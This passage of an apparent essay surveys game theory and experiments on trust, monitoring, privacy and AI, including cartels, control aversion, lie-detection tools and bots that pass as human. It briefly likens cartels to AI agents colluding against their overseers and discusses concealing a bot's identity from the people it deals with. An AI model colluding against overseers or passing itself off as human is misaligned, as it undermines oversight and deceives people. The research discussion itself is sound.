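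The argument assumes that nobody gains individually by using the extra detail. Alice and Bob can ignore a detail about a past month if it doesn't affect what they should do now. But the date of a borrower's default helps a lender predict whether he will repay her, so she will use it even though lenders as a group would be better off if she ignored it.

### Why late information can be better

The timing of information matters as well as its accuracy. Suppose the statements are no more accurate than before, but Alice and Bob receive them two at a time, every two months, and Alice considers leaving only if both statements contain a flag.

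If Bob is honest, the chance of two flags is 1%. If he cheats in one of the two months, it rises by 8 percentage points to 9%. To deter him from cheating once to gain 80, the penalty for two flags has to average 1,000, because 8% of 1,000 is 80. That penalty also deters him from cheating twice, which would raise the chance of two flags to 81%. An honest Bob then loses 1% of 1,000, or 10, every two months on average. This is 5 a month, half as much as before.

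| Statements arrive | Penalty needed | Cost of mistakes per month |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 100 | 10 |
| Every two months | 1,000 | 5 |
| Every three months | 10,000 | 3.3 |

These figures ignore Bob's impatience within each period. The gain comes from using one threat to deter cheating across several months. An honest person rarely gets two flags in a row, so Alice seldom has to carry out the threat.

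Bob has to be as uninformed as Alice for this to work. If he saw the first month's statement and found no flag, he would know that she couldn't have two flags at the end, so he could safely cheat in the second month. Agreeing to ignore the early statement wouldn't help, because he would still know what it said.

Delay also requires a valuable relationship, because Alice has to be able to threaten Bob with a large enough loss. Her future business has to be worth at least 100 to him if statements come monthly, and at least 10,000 if they come every three months. If he is dishonest, she finds out later than she would with monthly statements. Delay is therefore useful for partners who expect to work together for a long time, but not for a lender dealing with a stranger.

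### Cartels that hide their sales

Companies that fix prices or divide up a market also have to trust each other. Sharing sales figures can help a member choose the most profitable time to cheat, even though the usual view is that members need this information to tell whether others are cheating.

Suppose Alice's and Bob's companies have agreed to stay out of each other's towns. Business in Alice's town is booming or slow with equal probability, and last month's sales show which. If Bob enters her town, he gains 100 during a boom and 20 when business is slow. Alice would notice at once from her falling sales, and the agreement would collapse, costing him 80 in future profits.

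If Bob can see Alice's sales figures, he invades as soon as her town is booming. If he can't, he expects an invasion to gain him 60 on average, which is less than 80, so he stays out. Secrecy therefore lets the cartel keep its prices high. If Bob could see the figures, Alice would have to make her town less attractive during booms to keep the agreement going, perhaps by charging less.

This depends on Alice being able to detect an invasion without Bob's figures. If Bob could cheat by secretly offering discounts to customers new to both companies, she might need his sales data to catch him, and sharing information would help the cartel.

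Cartel members cooperate at other people's expense, as do AI agents that collude against their overseers. An authority that wants to break up a cartel has to know how the members would use more data before publishing it. If they lack evidence of cheating, the data could help them hold the cartel together, but they might instead use it to choose the best moment to cheat.

### Players who care about privacy itself

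In all these examples, information matters only because of what someone does with it. But people may also dislike revealing something about themselves, whatever happens next. In *Privacy, Patience, and Protection*, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky show that even then, protection against outside observers can make people worse off in repeated games.

In their example, two buyers compete for the same kind of item in one auction after another. The item is worth 6 to each of them, and each can bid 0 or 2. The higher bidder wins and pays the bid, and a tie is settled at random. The average payoffs, with Alice's first, form a Prisoner's Dilemma in which bidding 0 means cooperating:

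| | Bob bids 0 | Bob bids 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice bids 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alice bids 2 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Each buyer is either very patient, caring only about the long-run average, or very impatient, caring only about the current auction. Neither wants an outside observer, whom Gradwohl and Smorodinsky call Big Brother, to find out that he is impatient, perhaps because he expects to bargain with the observer later and would get a worse deal.

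If the observer can see the bids, there is an equilibrium in which both buyers always bid 0, and each would respond to a high bid from the other by bidding high for ever. A patient buyer bids 0 because he fears this response. An impatient buyer doesn't care about the response, but a high bid would show the observer that he is impatient. If he values hiding this more than the extra 1 he could gain, he also bids 0. Since both types bid the same, the observer learns nothing about which buyers are patient, and neither buyer loses any privacy.

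If a law or software now hides the bids from the observer, an impatient buyer loses nothing by bidding 2 in the first auction. The other buyer still sees this bid and bids 2 from then on, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. Hiding the bids makes no difference if both buyers are patient, because they can cooperate without the observer.

Gradwohl and Smorodinsky generalise both parts of the argument. They prove that without privacy protection, impatient players who value their privacy more than anything they could gain by deviating once can reach every feasible outcome that gives each player at least what he could guarantee himself. This includes every such outcome that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse.

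With protection, some of these outcomes become impossible if both players are impatient and one-off equilibria, played alone or in rotation, can't produce all of the outcomes. The same is true with only one impatient player if the game is also symmetric and its payoffs contain no coincidences. The Stag Hunt doesn't have this problem because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium for players who consider only the current round.

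Protection is therefore most harmful here when people value privacy highly, because they cooperated out of fear of exposure. By contrast, the same two researchers found earlier that protection always benefits someone making a decision alone. She can stop worrying about observers and choose what suits her best, whereas in a game the other player may have been relying on that worry to keep her cooperating.

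Gradwohl and Smorodinsky concede that patience isn't the most obvious thing people want to keep secret, and their general proofs require players who are extremely patient or extremely impatient. They also count only the two players' payoffs. In the auction, the seller receives 2 each time the buyers compete and nothing when they cooperate, so protecting the buyers' privacy lowers their payoffs by exactly as much as it raises the seller's.

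Being watched can also trap people in bad outcomes. Suppose Alice would hate to look impatient, whichever type she is, and the observer would take any high bid as proof of impatience. In one equilibrium, she always bids 0 and Bob always bids 2, so he gets 4 every time and she gets nothing. She could earn at least 2 by bidding high, but she gives that up to protect her image. If the observer couldn't see her bids, she would have no reason to let Bob exploit her.

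## Experiments on people who are watched or checked

In theory, a selfish borrower behaves well as long as future lenders will see what he does. Experiments with real money show much the same pattern. But people also care about why a partner checks them or doesn't bother to check something himself, which standard models of trust usually leave out.

### A past choice or a promise

*Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you* (Bracht and Feltovich, 2009) compares two things a trustor might learn before deciding whether to invest: what the trustee did last time and what he promises to do now. In the game, a trustor who keeps her money gets 2 points and the trustee gets nothing. If she invests it, the trustee can either split the proceeds, which gives them 4 points each, or keep all 8. Investing therefore earns the trustor more on average only if trustees split more than half the time.

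The 240 participants were mostly undergraduates from University College London and Exeter University. They played five rounds of the ordinary game and then ten more, changing partners after every round. In the last ten rounds, some groups kept playing the ordinary game. In other groups, the trustor saw the trustee's most recent choice, got a message from the trustee announcing either "Keep" or "Split", or both. The message cost nothing to send, and the trustee was free to ignore it. Each point from two randomly chosen rounds was worth £1, and participants received about £10 on average.

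Everyone knew when the game would end, so neither kind of information should matter to players who are selfish and know that the others are too. The reasoning that unravelled Bob's series of loans applies here as well. The results were very different for the two kinds of information:

| Last ten rounds | Trustors who invested | Trustees who split when they could | Pairings that ended in a split |
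|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary game | 40% | 41% | 16% |
| Promise only | 41% | 40% | 16% |
| Last choice only | 63% | 82% | 52% |
| Both | 71% | 88% | 63% |

When trustors could see the trustee's last choice, the share of pairings that ended in a split more than tripled. Investing also became profitable, earning an average of 3.3 points, compared with 2 for keeping the money and 1.6 for investing in the ordinary game. The groups had behaved similarly in the first five rounds, so it is unlikely that the groups with records happened to have more trustworthy people.

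Trustors invested 83% of the time after seeing that the trustee had split and 18% of the time after seeing that the trustee had kept everything. Trustees who had split last time did so again in 85% of cases. In the few cases where a trustor invested in someone who had kept everything, the trustee split 52% of the time. At that rate an investment earns 2.1 points on average, so trustors gave up almost nothing by turning such a partner down.

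When trustees had a record, they split 80% to 90% of the time for several rounds, but the rate dropped steeply over the last one or two rounds, to about the level in the groups without records. Many trustees had evidently been splitting because the next partner would find out, so a good record was a poor guide to what a trustee would do once nobody would see his choice.

Bracht and Feltovich offer two explanations, and their experiment can't distinguish between them. One is the reputation theory from the previous section, in which selfish trustees imitate honest ones until the end approaches. The other is that people don't reason far enough ahead. They rarely manage more than a few steps of reasoning, which is enough when there are no records, because each round is then a separate problem that takes only a step or two. With records, a player has to work backwards from the last round to see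 that cooperation should unravel.

The experiment is good evidence that observation helps, but its conditions were favourable. The record was free and always correct, and the stakes were a few pounds. Longer records haven't always worked so well. Bracht and Feltovich cite two experiments in which trustors could see a stranger's entire history. Huck and colleagues found no more cooperation than without the history, while Bolton and colleagues found an increase.

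Promises can work better than they did in this experiment. A "Split" message made trustors somewhat more willing to invest in a few early rounds, but the effect faded. The message was a single word sent by computer from an anonymous stranger, and cooperation usually rises a good deal when people can talk freely, especially face to face. In an earlier experiment, Bracht and Feltovich made trustees pay a penalty for breaking their word, and a high enough penalty led to very high levels of cooperation. This fits the Joint Project game, where a selfish Alice's promise not to look at the password was worthless unless something made it binding.

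This experiment comes closer to simulation than the others in this section, because the trustor learned something about how the trustee was likely to act. But she saw only his last choice, whereas a simulation would show the one he was about to make. The trustee also had no reason to take the check personally, since the experimenters showed every trustee's last choice to his next partner.

### When a check signals distrust

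Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied a restriction that one person can choose to impose on another. An agent has 120 points and decides how many to give to a principal, who is in effect his employer. The principal receives two points for each point the agent gives. Before the agent decides, the principal can either let him give any amount or require a small minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment.

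A selfish agent gives exactly the minimum if the principal imposes one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always impose it. Yet most agents gave less when the principal imposed the minimum. With a minimum of 10, agents gave about 17.5 points on average, compared with about 23 when the principal left them free to give any amount. Imposing a minimum of 5 cut the average by about half, while imposing a minimum of 20 made little difference to the average.

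A minimum can help or hurt the principal, depending on how generous agents react to it. Suppose 40% of agents are selfish and give nothing, while the other 60% would freely give 30 points, for an average of 18. A minimum of 10 makes each selfish agent give 10 points. If the generous agents don't mind the minimum and still give 30, the average rises to 22. If they resent it and cut their gift to 20, the average falls to 16, which is less than the 18 the principal would have received by trusting them.

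The hidden cost is the 10 points that each generous agent holds back. The minimum backfires if these losses add up to more than the extra points it gets from selfish agents, which in this example happens when each generous agent cuts more than 6.7 points. With a minimum of 20, the principal can't lose in this example, because every agent has to give at least 20, which is more than the old average of 18. A weak check can therefore be worse than either a strong one or none at all.

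Most agents who reacted badly said that they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Inferring distrust is reasonable, because a principal who expected 30 points would gain nothing from demanding 10, so by demanding 10 she reveals that she expects little. An agent who gives partly to meet her expectations then has less reason to give.

Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters set the minimum. Agents gave more in that version than when the principal imposed the same minimum herself. This suggests they were reacting more to her decision than to the limit.

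Later experiments found weaker effects. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants. They largely confirmed that hidden costs exist, but these were usually too small to make control backfire. When they asked participants how they would feel about being controlled in imaginary workplaces, the answers resembled those in the original study. In another experiment, where pay was fixed whatever participants decided, the hidden costs again outweighed the benefits. People may therefore object to control more strongly when objecting does not reduce their pay.

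The reaction may also depend on where people grew up. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) compare control aversion, the tendency to work less willingly under enforcement, among older and younger people in East and West Germany. Only the older East Germans had lived long under a coercive state, so the comparison can help separate the effect of the political system from ordinary differences between generations.

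These results don't show that checking is a bad idea in general. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, the principal restricts what the agent can do without learning anything about him, and he can infer something about her from that choice. People can infer the same thing from being checked, and their reaction would make looking less worthwhile in a game like Bobble's. Suppose Alice deals with a human adviser who has the same payoffs as Bobble, but who keeps an extra 5 for himself when he has been honest and finds out that she checked him. Looking then lowers her payoff by up to 12 instead of 7. In equilibrium, he could cheat 11.4% of the time instead of 7%, and her average payoff would fall from 16.25 to about 10.7, which is still more than she would get if she couldn't look at all.

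Bracht and Feltovich point out that observation in their experiment didn't drive out voluntary cooperation the way outside rules often do. They suspect that the instructions helped by presenting the record as information rather than as a way to make people behave. Another possible reason is that the record applied to everyone and no trustor had asked for it, so it revealed little about what any one trustor expected.

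### Cooperating without looking

People can also learn about a partner's motives by watching what he chooses to find out. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how long it is. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) explains this with a model called the envelope game.

Suppose Bob is the trustee in a relationship with Alice that may last for many rounds. In each round, he gets a sealed envelope containing a note of how much he could gain by cheating her. The temptation is usually low but sometimes high. He can open the envelope or leave it closed, and then he cooperates or cheats. Alice sees whether he opened it and what he did, then decides whether to end the relationship. If she continues it, there is another round with probability *w*.

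Bob earns *a* in a round when he cooperates. If he cheats, he earns *L* when the temptation is low and *H* when it is high. The temptation is low with probability *p*. Both *L* and *H* are greater than *a*, so he always earns more in the short run by cheating. Alice gains when he cooperates and loses when he cheats. Her loss is so large that she would rather have no partner than one who cooperates only when the temptation is low.

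If Alice leaves as soon as Bob opens an envelope, he can look only once. He has nothing left to protect after that, so he might as well cheat, which earns him *pL* + (1 - *p*)*H* on average. If he never looks and always cooperates, he earns *a* in every round until chance ends the relationship, or *a*/(1 - *w*) in total. Cooperating without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

*a*/(1 - *w*) ≥ *pL* + (1 - *p*)*H*.

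Now suppose Alice doesn't mind if Bob looks and leaves only if he cheats. When he opens an envelope and finds a high temptation, he compares *H* with the value of the whole relationship. He keeps cooperating only if

*a*/(1 - *w*) ≥ *H*.

This condition is harder to meet, because the relationship has to be worth more than the largest temptation and not just the average one.

Suppose cooperation earns Bob and Alice 20 each per round, as in the original loan, and cheating costs Alice 100. Bob's temptation is 30 with 80% probability and 300 with 20% probability. The chance of another round is 80%, so the relationship lasts five rounds on average and is worth 100 to Bob. The average temptation is 84, which is less than 100, so he cooperates if he doesn't look. If he looks, he will cheat as soon as he sees that the temptation is 300.

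Alice is right to leave a partner who looks, because if he cooperates four times out of five and cheats the fifth, she loses 4 per round on average. With these numbers, she can rely on a partner who looks only if the relationship is expected to last at least 15 rounds, but 4.2 rounds are enough for one who doesn't.

As in the cartel example, Bob behaves well because he can weigh only the average temptation, but here he chooses not to find out how large the temptation is. Its size has to stay hidden from him, and Alice has to be able to see that he hasn't looked, because he would look every time if she couldn't tell.

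Bob's looking does Alice no harm by itself, so she might not bother to punish it. Hoffman and colleagues answer that if there is even a small chance that he will look, she does better by paying attention to whether he has. There is always a bad equilibrium too, in which Bob cheats and Alice leaves every time.

Like Duclaux and colleagues, Hoffman and colleagues simulated how successful strategies spread through a population. Some populations ended up cooperating without looking, and others ended up always cheating. When the relationship was valuable enough, some settled on a mixture of cooperators who looked and cooperators who didn't. The researchers don't claim that people reason their way to these strategies, so people could come to feel that calculating is wrong without knowing why. They suggest this is why friends dislike keeping track of favours and why voters distrust politicians who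 consult the polls before taking a position.

A long relationship isn't essential. In *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015) propose a version played only once. Bob first decides whether to learn the payoffs. Alice sees whether he has looked and decides whether to deal with him, and then he cooperates or cheats.

Suppose Bob earns 20 by cooperating, while cheating earns him 70 one time in five and nothing otherwise. If he hasn't looked at what cheating would earn him, he expects only 14 from it, so he cooperates. If he has looked, he cheats whenever it would earn him 70. If Alice gains 20 when he cooperates and loses 100 when he cheats, she again loses 4 on average by dealing with a Bob who has looked, so she refuses. Bob therefore gets 20 if he doesn't look and nothing if he does. Here cooperating has to earn him more on average than cheating,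 whereas in the repeated game the fear of losing Alice's business was enough.

### Do people trust those who don't calculate?

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two experiments. In the first, participants chose whether to find out the cost of helping before deciding whether to help. In the second, the researchers measured how long participants took to decide.

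In both experiments, people were more likely to help without calculating the cost when others could observe how they decided. If people skipped the calculation only to save effort, being watched should make no difference. Jordan and colleagues also found that people trusted these helpers more than those who had weighed the cost first, and that the trust was justified. If untrustworthy people could skip the calculation just as easily, observers would soon learn to ignore whether a helper had calculated.

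The evidence is weaker than these results suggest. FORRT's *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, an entry on the study in a database of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat it. That attempt was part of a project in which Felix Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online social science experiments and found a significant effect in the same direction as the original in 54% of them. One failure doesn't show that there is no effect, but the database lists no successful replication.

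Hoffman and colleagues cite some indirect support. In one experiment, participants read about people who had found a lost wallet, and they thought better of those who returned it without hesitating. The result agrees with the theory, but judging a character in a story is easier than staking money on a stranger. Another explanation of quick cooperation, the social heuristics hypothesis, is that cooperating usually benefits people in daily life, so they do it out of habit, without the effort of thinking. The two explanations are compatible, but only the signalling theory predicts that people will want others to see that they didn't stop to think.

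*Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* describes a model in which people first decide whether to contribute to a common project, and others then decide whom to trust. Patient people are more willing both to contribute and to repay trust later, so a contribution is evidence of trustworthiness. This holds even if the project is worthless, as with some displays of loyalty, because the evidence depends on what contributors give up and not on what the contribution achieves. Observers who are unsure of someone's loyalty may demand a sacrifice even if he claims a good excuse for not making one. Being watched can therefore lead people to waste effort on looking trustworthy.

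### Curtains on a factory floor

*The Transparency Paradox* (2012) reports a field experiment by Ethan Bernstein that is among the best-known evidence that privacy can improve results at work. It differs from Bracht and Feltovich's work, in which trustors learned something about what a partner was likely to do, and from the experiments on minimums and on looking, which are about what people infer from each other's motives.

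Bernstein studied a huge mobile phone factory in China, where managers could see the production lines from across the floor. Observers he placed among the workers found that they knew better ways of doing the job than the official one but hid them when managers were near. Hiding these methods and pretending to follow the rules took effort. Bernstein then had curtains put up around some of the lines. Output on those lines rose by roughly 10% to 15%, and the improvement lasted. Behind the curtains, workers could try out new methods and fix small problems without explaining themselves.

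The experiment took place in one factory, on a few lines. The curtains may also have helped in other ways, such as reducing distractions, and some workers may have tried harder because they knew their line had been singled out.

The factory experiment also wasn't a trust game, because nobody on the factory floor was deciding whether to rely on a person who could then take the gain. The workers used their privacy to do the job better, and the managers would have wanted the same result if they had understood the method. The curtains hid only how the workers did the job, and the factory still counted the finished phones. If output had fallen, the managers could have taken the curtains down the next day, but a lender who sees only the outcome learns of a default after she has lost her money.

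## AI surveillance and the prediction of people and AI agents

"AI surveillance" can mean that companies, employers and governments use AI to watch people and predict what they will do. It can also mean that people and other agents inspect an AI system by reading its code or running a copy of it, as Alice did when she hired a programmer to test Bobble's AI.

AI makes it easier to predict how both people and AI agents will behave. A company can run the same predictive model on every customer, and anyone with access to a language model can test it in the same situation a thousand times before dealing with it.

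When looking gets easier for only one side, the theory predicts opposite effects in different games. In one, Bobble cheats less often and Alice gains, but in the Joint Project game, honest business almost disappears and Alice loses too. Easy prediction of people works like the password game only under certain conditions, which an everyday example makes clearer.

### A shop that knows what its customers will pay

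Suppose Alice runs a shop and Bob has to spend $5 to get there. When he sees the item he came for, he will learn whether it is worth $60 or $100 to him, which are equally likely. The item costs Alice nothing, and she names a price when he arrives.

If she can't tell how much he likes the item, she charges $60 and always sells it. A price of $100 would earn her only $50 on average. Bob pays $60 for something worth $80 to him on average, so after paying for the trip he is $15 better off.

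Suppose Alice has an AI that predicts exactly what the item is worth to Bob. She charges him that amount, so he gains nothing from the purchase and loses the $5 he spent on the trip. If he expects this, he stays at home, and Alice loses a $60 sale. The prediction lets her take everything Bob would have gained, as the stolen password did, but without breaking the law.

If the AI's predictions are right less than 60% of the time, Alice does better to ignore them. Above 60%, she charges $100 whenever the AI predicts that Bob values the item highly, and Bob gets a bargain only when the AI underestimates how much he values it.

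| Accuracy of the prediction | Bob's average | Alice's average |
|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | $15 | $60 |
| 70% | $1 | $65 |
| 75% | $0 | $67.50 |
| Above 75% | $0 (stays at home) | $0 |

Alice therefore gains money at Bob's expense when her AI's predictions are mediocre, but she loses the customer when they are very good. She would then gain by making the AI less accurate.

Bob also has to know about the AI. If he doesn't, he keeps coming and loses $5 each time, and Alice earns $80 on average. When only some customers know, the ones who know stay home, and Alice gains from perfect prediction as long as more than three-quarters of her customers don't know about it. She then has a reason to keep the surveillance secret.

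Even a customer who knows about the AI may have no alternative. If Alice runs the only pharmacy in town and going without would cost Bob $20, he will make the trip and pay whatever she asks. If the law made her charge everyone the same price, she couldn't use the prediction against him. Surveillance hurts both sides only if the prediction is accurate, the person watched foresees it and can stay away, and knowing the prediction is enough for the watcher to take something.

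### An AI lie detector

Real predictions of people can be far from perfect. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) tested how people use a cheap but unreliable lie detector. They paid people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans, with a £2 bonus if a later reader believed the false one. They then trained BERT, an open-source language model from Google, to tell the true statements from the false ones. It classified 67% of the statements correctly, recognising 81% of the lies but only 53% of the true statements.

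Another 2,040 people acted as judges. Each read one statement, knowing that half of all the statements were lies, and earned 50p for judging it correctly. They also knew that an accusation could cost the writer a bonus. Some judges had no tool, some saw its prediction automatically, and some could buy the prediction for 5p. The following counts, out of 255 liars and 255 honest writers in each case, can be worked out from the published percentages:

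| | Liars accused | Honest writers accused | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 | 58 | 46% |
| Prediction shown to everyone | 94 | 61 | 56% |
| Prediction on sale | 83 | 79 | 51% |
| Tool alone | 206 | 120 | 67% |

Without the tool, judges rarely accused anyone, and they were wrong more than half the time when they did. Showing everyone the prediction more than doubled the number of liars caught and led to only three more false accusations. This is good evidence that even an unreliable check can help.

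When judges had to ask for the tool's prediction, 31% did. Those who asked accused the writer in 85% of the cases where the tool predicted a lie, compared with 40% among judges who saw the prediction without asking. Judges accused more of the honest writers with the tool than without it, and the judges as a whole did no better than chance.

The judges who requested the prediction weren't simply more suspicious. In a fourth group, judges could request the prediction but then learned it was unavailable. Those who had requested it accused 28% of writers, and those who hadn't accused 21%, a difference that could be due to chance. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the tool may let people shift responsibility for an accusation onto a machine. But judges were more likely to request the prediction if they thought the tool made few false accusations, so they also cared about its accuracy.

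For someone interested only in the bonus, the prediction was worth buying. Guessing at random earns 25p on average and following the tool earns about 33p, so the 5p prediction was worth roughly 8p. But *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), another study of AI lie detection, points out that the judges couldn't work this out because they weren't told how accurate the tool was.

Following the tool every time wouldn't necessarily be better for society. Judges who did so would have caught 112 more liars than the judges who saw the prediction automatically, but they would also have accused 59 more honest people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a false accusation harms the accused, and that harm doesn't affect the judge's bonus.

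The experiment covers only half of what the theory describes, because the researchers told the writers when to lie. The writers therefore couldn't respond to the lie detector by becoming more honest or refusing to take part. Von Schenk and colleagues think that such tools could spread distrust or discourage lying, and that a short online experiment can't show which effect would be larger in the long run.

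### Working under an algorithm

People may also react to who or what is watching them. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*, report four experiments comparing human and algorithmic monitoring.

In one study, 157 students joined a video call and thought up themes for an amusement park. They believed either a research assistant or an AI was monitoring them. The "AI Technology Feed" on the call was really an account the researchers had set up. After three minutes, every group got a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for the park. Those who thought an AI was watching came up with 6.1 ideas on average, compared with 8.4 for the others. When asked for feedback, 31% of them criticised the monitoring, compared with 7% of those who thought a person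 was watching.

The assistant had spoken to the students, while the AI had sent a written message, which could explain some of the difference. In a second version with 117 participants, both kinds of monitor sent written messages and stayed on the call throughout. The gap narrowed, but participants monitored by the AI still produced fewer ideas, 6.2 against 7.7. They also felt less free to act as they liked. This feeling could account statistically for their extra criticism but not for their smaller number of ideas, which remains unexplained.

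The purpose of the monitoring seems to matter more than who does it. Schlund and Zitek asked 814 people to imagine working in a call centre where either an algorithm or a person analysed some of their calls. They rated their intention to quit on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Purpose of the monitoring | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate performance | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| To give feedback for development | 4.34 | 4.55 |

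Neither difference between the algorithm and the person is statistically significant. Changing the purpose of the algorithm's monitoring had a larger effect, lowering the average by almost a full point. This fits the experiments on the hidden costs of control, where people seemed to react to what a restriction implied about the person imposing it.

None of these experiments included an unmonitored group, so they can't show whether monitoring itself does more harm than good. They do suggest that replacing a human supervisor with an algorithm can make people work less willingly, though the call-centre answers were about an imaginary job.

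Cheaper monitoring may help people trust each other. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (2025) presents an evolutionary model in which trusting a partner means no longer paying to check everything he does. Trust lowers monitoring costs while cooperation continues, so trusting strategies can spread in many kinds of games. These strategies raise overall cooperation when the temptation to defect is high, but not in games like the Stag Hunt, where cooperating is already the best reply to a cooperator. In the model, players still need to be able to check the partners they trust, and lowering very high monitoring costs can help trusting strategies succeed.

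### Bots that pass as human

People may cooperate more with a machine if they don't know it is one. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partner. The partner was either another person or a bot running a learning algorithm called S++. The researchers told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and told the rest the opposite.

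People cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, whatever they believed about their partner. The bots did better mainly because cooperation between humans declined over time, while the bots kept it steady. But people cooperated less with any partner they thought was a bot. Revealing a bot's identity reduced cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, which eliminated its advantage.

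Experience didn't overcome this prejudice. It wasn't statistically detectable in the first round, but it appeared in the second, regardless of what the partner had just done, and lasted for all 50 rounds. The researchers also told 190 other participants that people did better if they treated the bot like a human, but this made essentially no difference.

These bots were simple by today's standards and could only choose between cooperating and defecting. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, later ran a similar test with a January 2023 version of ChatGPT. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played five games, and ChatGPT sometimes decided for one of the two players. That player still received the payoff, so treating the AI badly hurt a real person.

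In the experiment's trust game, the trustor could send 2 tokens, which the experimenters tripled, and the trustee could return any part of the 6 tokens.

| | Human decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trustors who sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Tokens that trustees returned | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperation in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |

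In other groups, players could hand a decision over to ChatGPT without their partner finding out. Partners expected this to happen often, and players did it in 41% of cases, compared with 38% when the partner would know. Yet people who couldn't tell who had made the decision behaved as if they were dealing with a human. Someone who accounted for the chance of facing an AI would have trusted somewhat less.

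The lower trust was sometimes justified. ChatGPT often trusted others but returned little as a trustee, so knowing they were playing with it helped trustors protect their money. But in the Stag Hunt it always cooperated, so anyone who didn't rely on it got 5 tokens instead of 8. It also always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who defected got 8 instead of 5, at the expense of the person ChatGPT represented.

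Learning that a partner is an AI is therefore a poor substitute for learning how it behaves. The participants knew only that their partner was an AI. Their trust fell by 12 percentage points in the game where the AI returned little, but they also cooperated 6 or 7 points less often in the two games where it always cooperated.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. In single rounds of a trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese participants cooperated with AI agents as much as with humans, while the Americans cooperated less with AI agents.

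Whether a partner is an AI may also matter less in a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people contributed to a common pool and received only anonymous totals as feedback. The group's behaviour predicted their contributions, but labelling one member as an AI did not. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that AI neither consistently weakens nor strengthens cooperation. It notes that studies have repeatedly found that people cooperate less with machines, but that rewards and punishments can reduce this tendency.

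### Whether bots should be allowed to hide

If people cooperate more with a bot they think is human, it might seem better for everyone not to tell them. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues argue that the people who deal with the bot must make that choice. These people can't decide case by case, because a bot that asks for permission to pass as human reveals that it is a bot. They would have to agree in advance on a policy that allows this deception in certain situations.

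Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues compare this with orchestras that hold auditions behind a screen so that the jury can't see who is playing. A jury may accept the screen because it wants to choose the best musician without prejudice. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because the screen makes the audition both fairer and more effective, whereas hiding a bot may conflict with respect for the people who deal with it.

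In Nature Middle East (2019), Mittelstadt responded to the study by calling for a right to know in most situations, or at least where the interaction could cause material or psychological harm. He added that developers who care mainly about efficiency may overlook the hard-to-measure benefits of dealing with another person.

We can judge a case of concealment by asking whether the person denied the information would have agreed to it beforehand. Alice would agree not to see Bob's password, since she earns far more when she can't look. A trustor in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues would have less reason to agree, because the concealment could lead her to send money to an AI that returns little of it. Her consent would depend on how the AI behaves, so someone would have to test it first.

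Dvorak and colleagues found that payoffs in their experiment fell most when the use of AI was disclosed, but they don't recommend secrecy. They think disclosure rules, such as those in the EU's AI Act, should be combined with measures that give people grounds for trust, such as rigorous independent testing. They also warn that their results may not apply to repeated dealings, where people could learn how an AI behaves. People might also learn from those dealings to distrust every partner who could be a hidden bot.

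### When the predictor ignores rare events

AI agents can also predict each other, but a prediction that is accurate on average can still miss what makes cooperation possible. *Machine-Learning to Trust* (Spiegler, 2025) shows this in a model with an endless line of players. Each player decides whether to help the player before him. If he helps, he loses *θ*, which is between 0 and 1. If the next player helps him, he gains 1. He knows *θ* and whether the player before him helped.

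A player has a reason to help only if helping makes the next player more likely to help him. Suppose helping lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 and being helped raises it by 1. If players always help those who have helped, and help those who haven't 70% of the time, then helping raises a player's chance of being helped by 30 percentage points. That is worth 0.3 on average, exactly what he loses by helping. Each player is therefore willing to follow this rule, so everyone can help all the time.

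Suppose the players rely on a machine-learning algorithm to predict behaviour, and the algorithm favours simple predictions. It groups past situations and predicts the average behaviour in each group. It adds a group only if doing so reduces the average squared error of its predictions by at least *c*, the penalty for complexity. Such penalties are common in machine learning because they stop an algorithm from treating random noise as a real pattern.

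If the threat of refusal keeps everyone helping, the data contain no refusals. Nothing in the data then leads the algorithm to put refusals in a separate group, so it predicts that people will help whatever happens. A player who believes this prediction expects to do better by not helping, and cooperation breaks down.

Some people therefore have to refuse for the others to keep helping. With a single cost level, separating the two cases reduces the error by *p*(1 - *p*)*θ*², where *p* is the share of players who help and *θ* is the cost of helping. If *θ* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.01, this reduction is large enough only if *p* is at most about 87%, so at least one player in eight has to refuse, or the algorithm will ignore the consequences of refusing. At the same *θ*, cooperation is impossible if *c* is above 0.0225.

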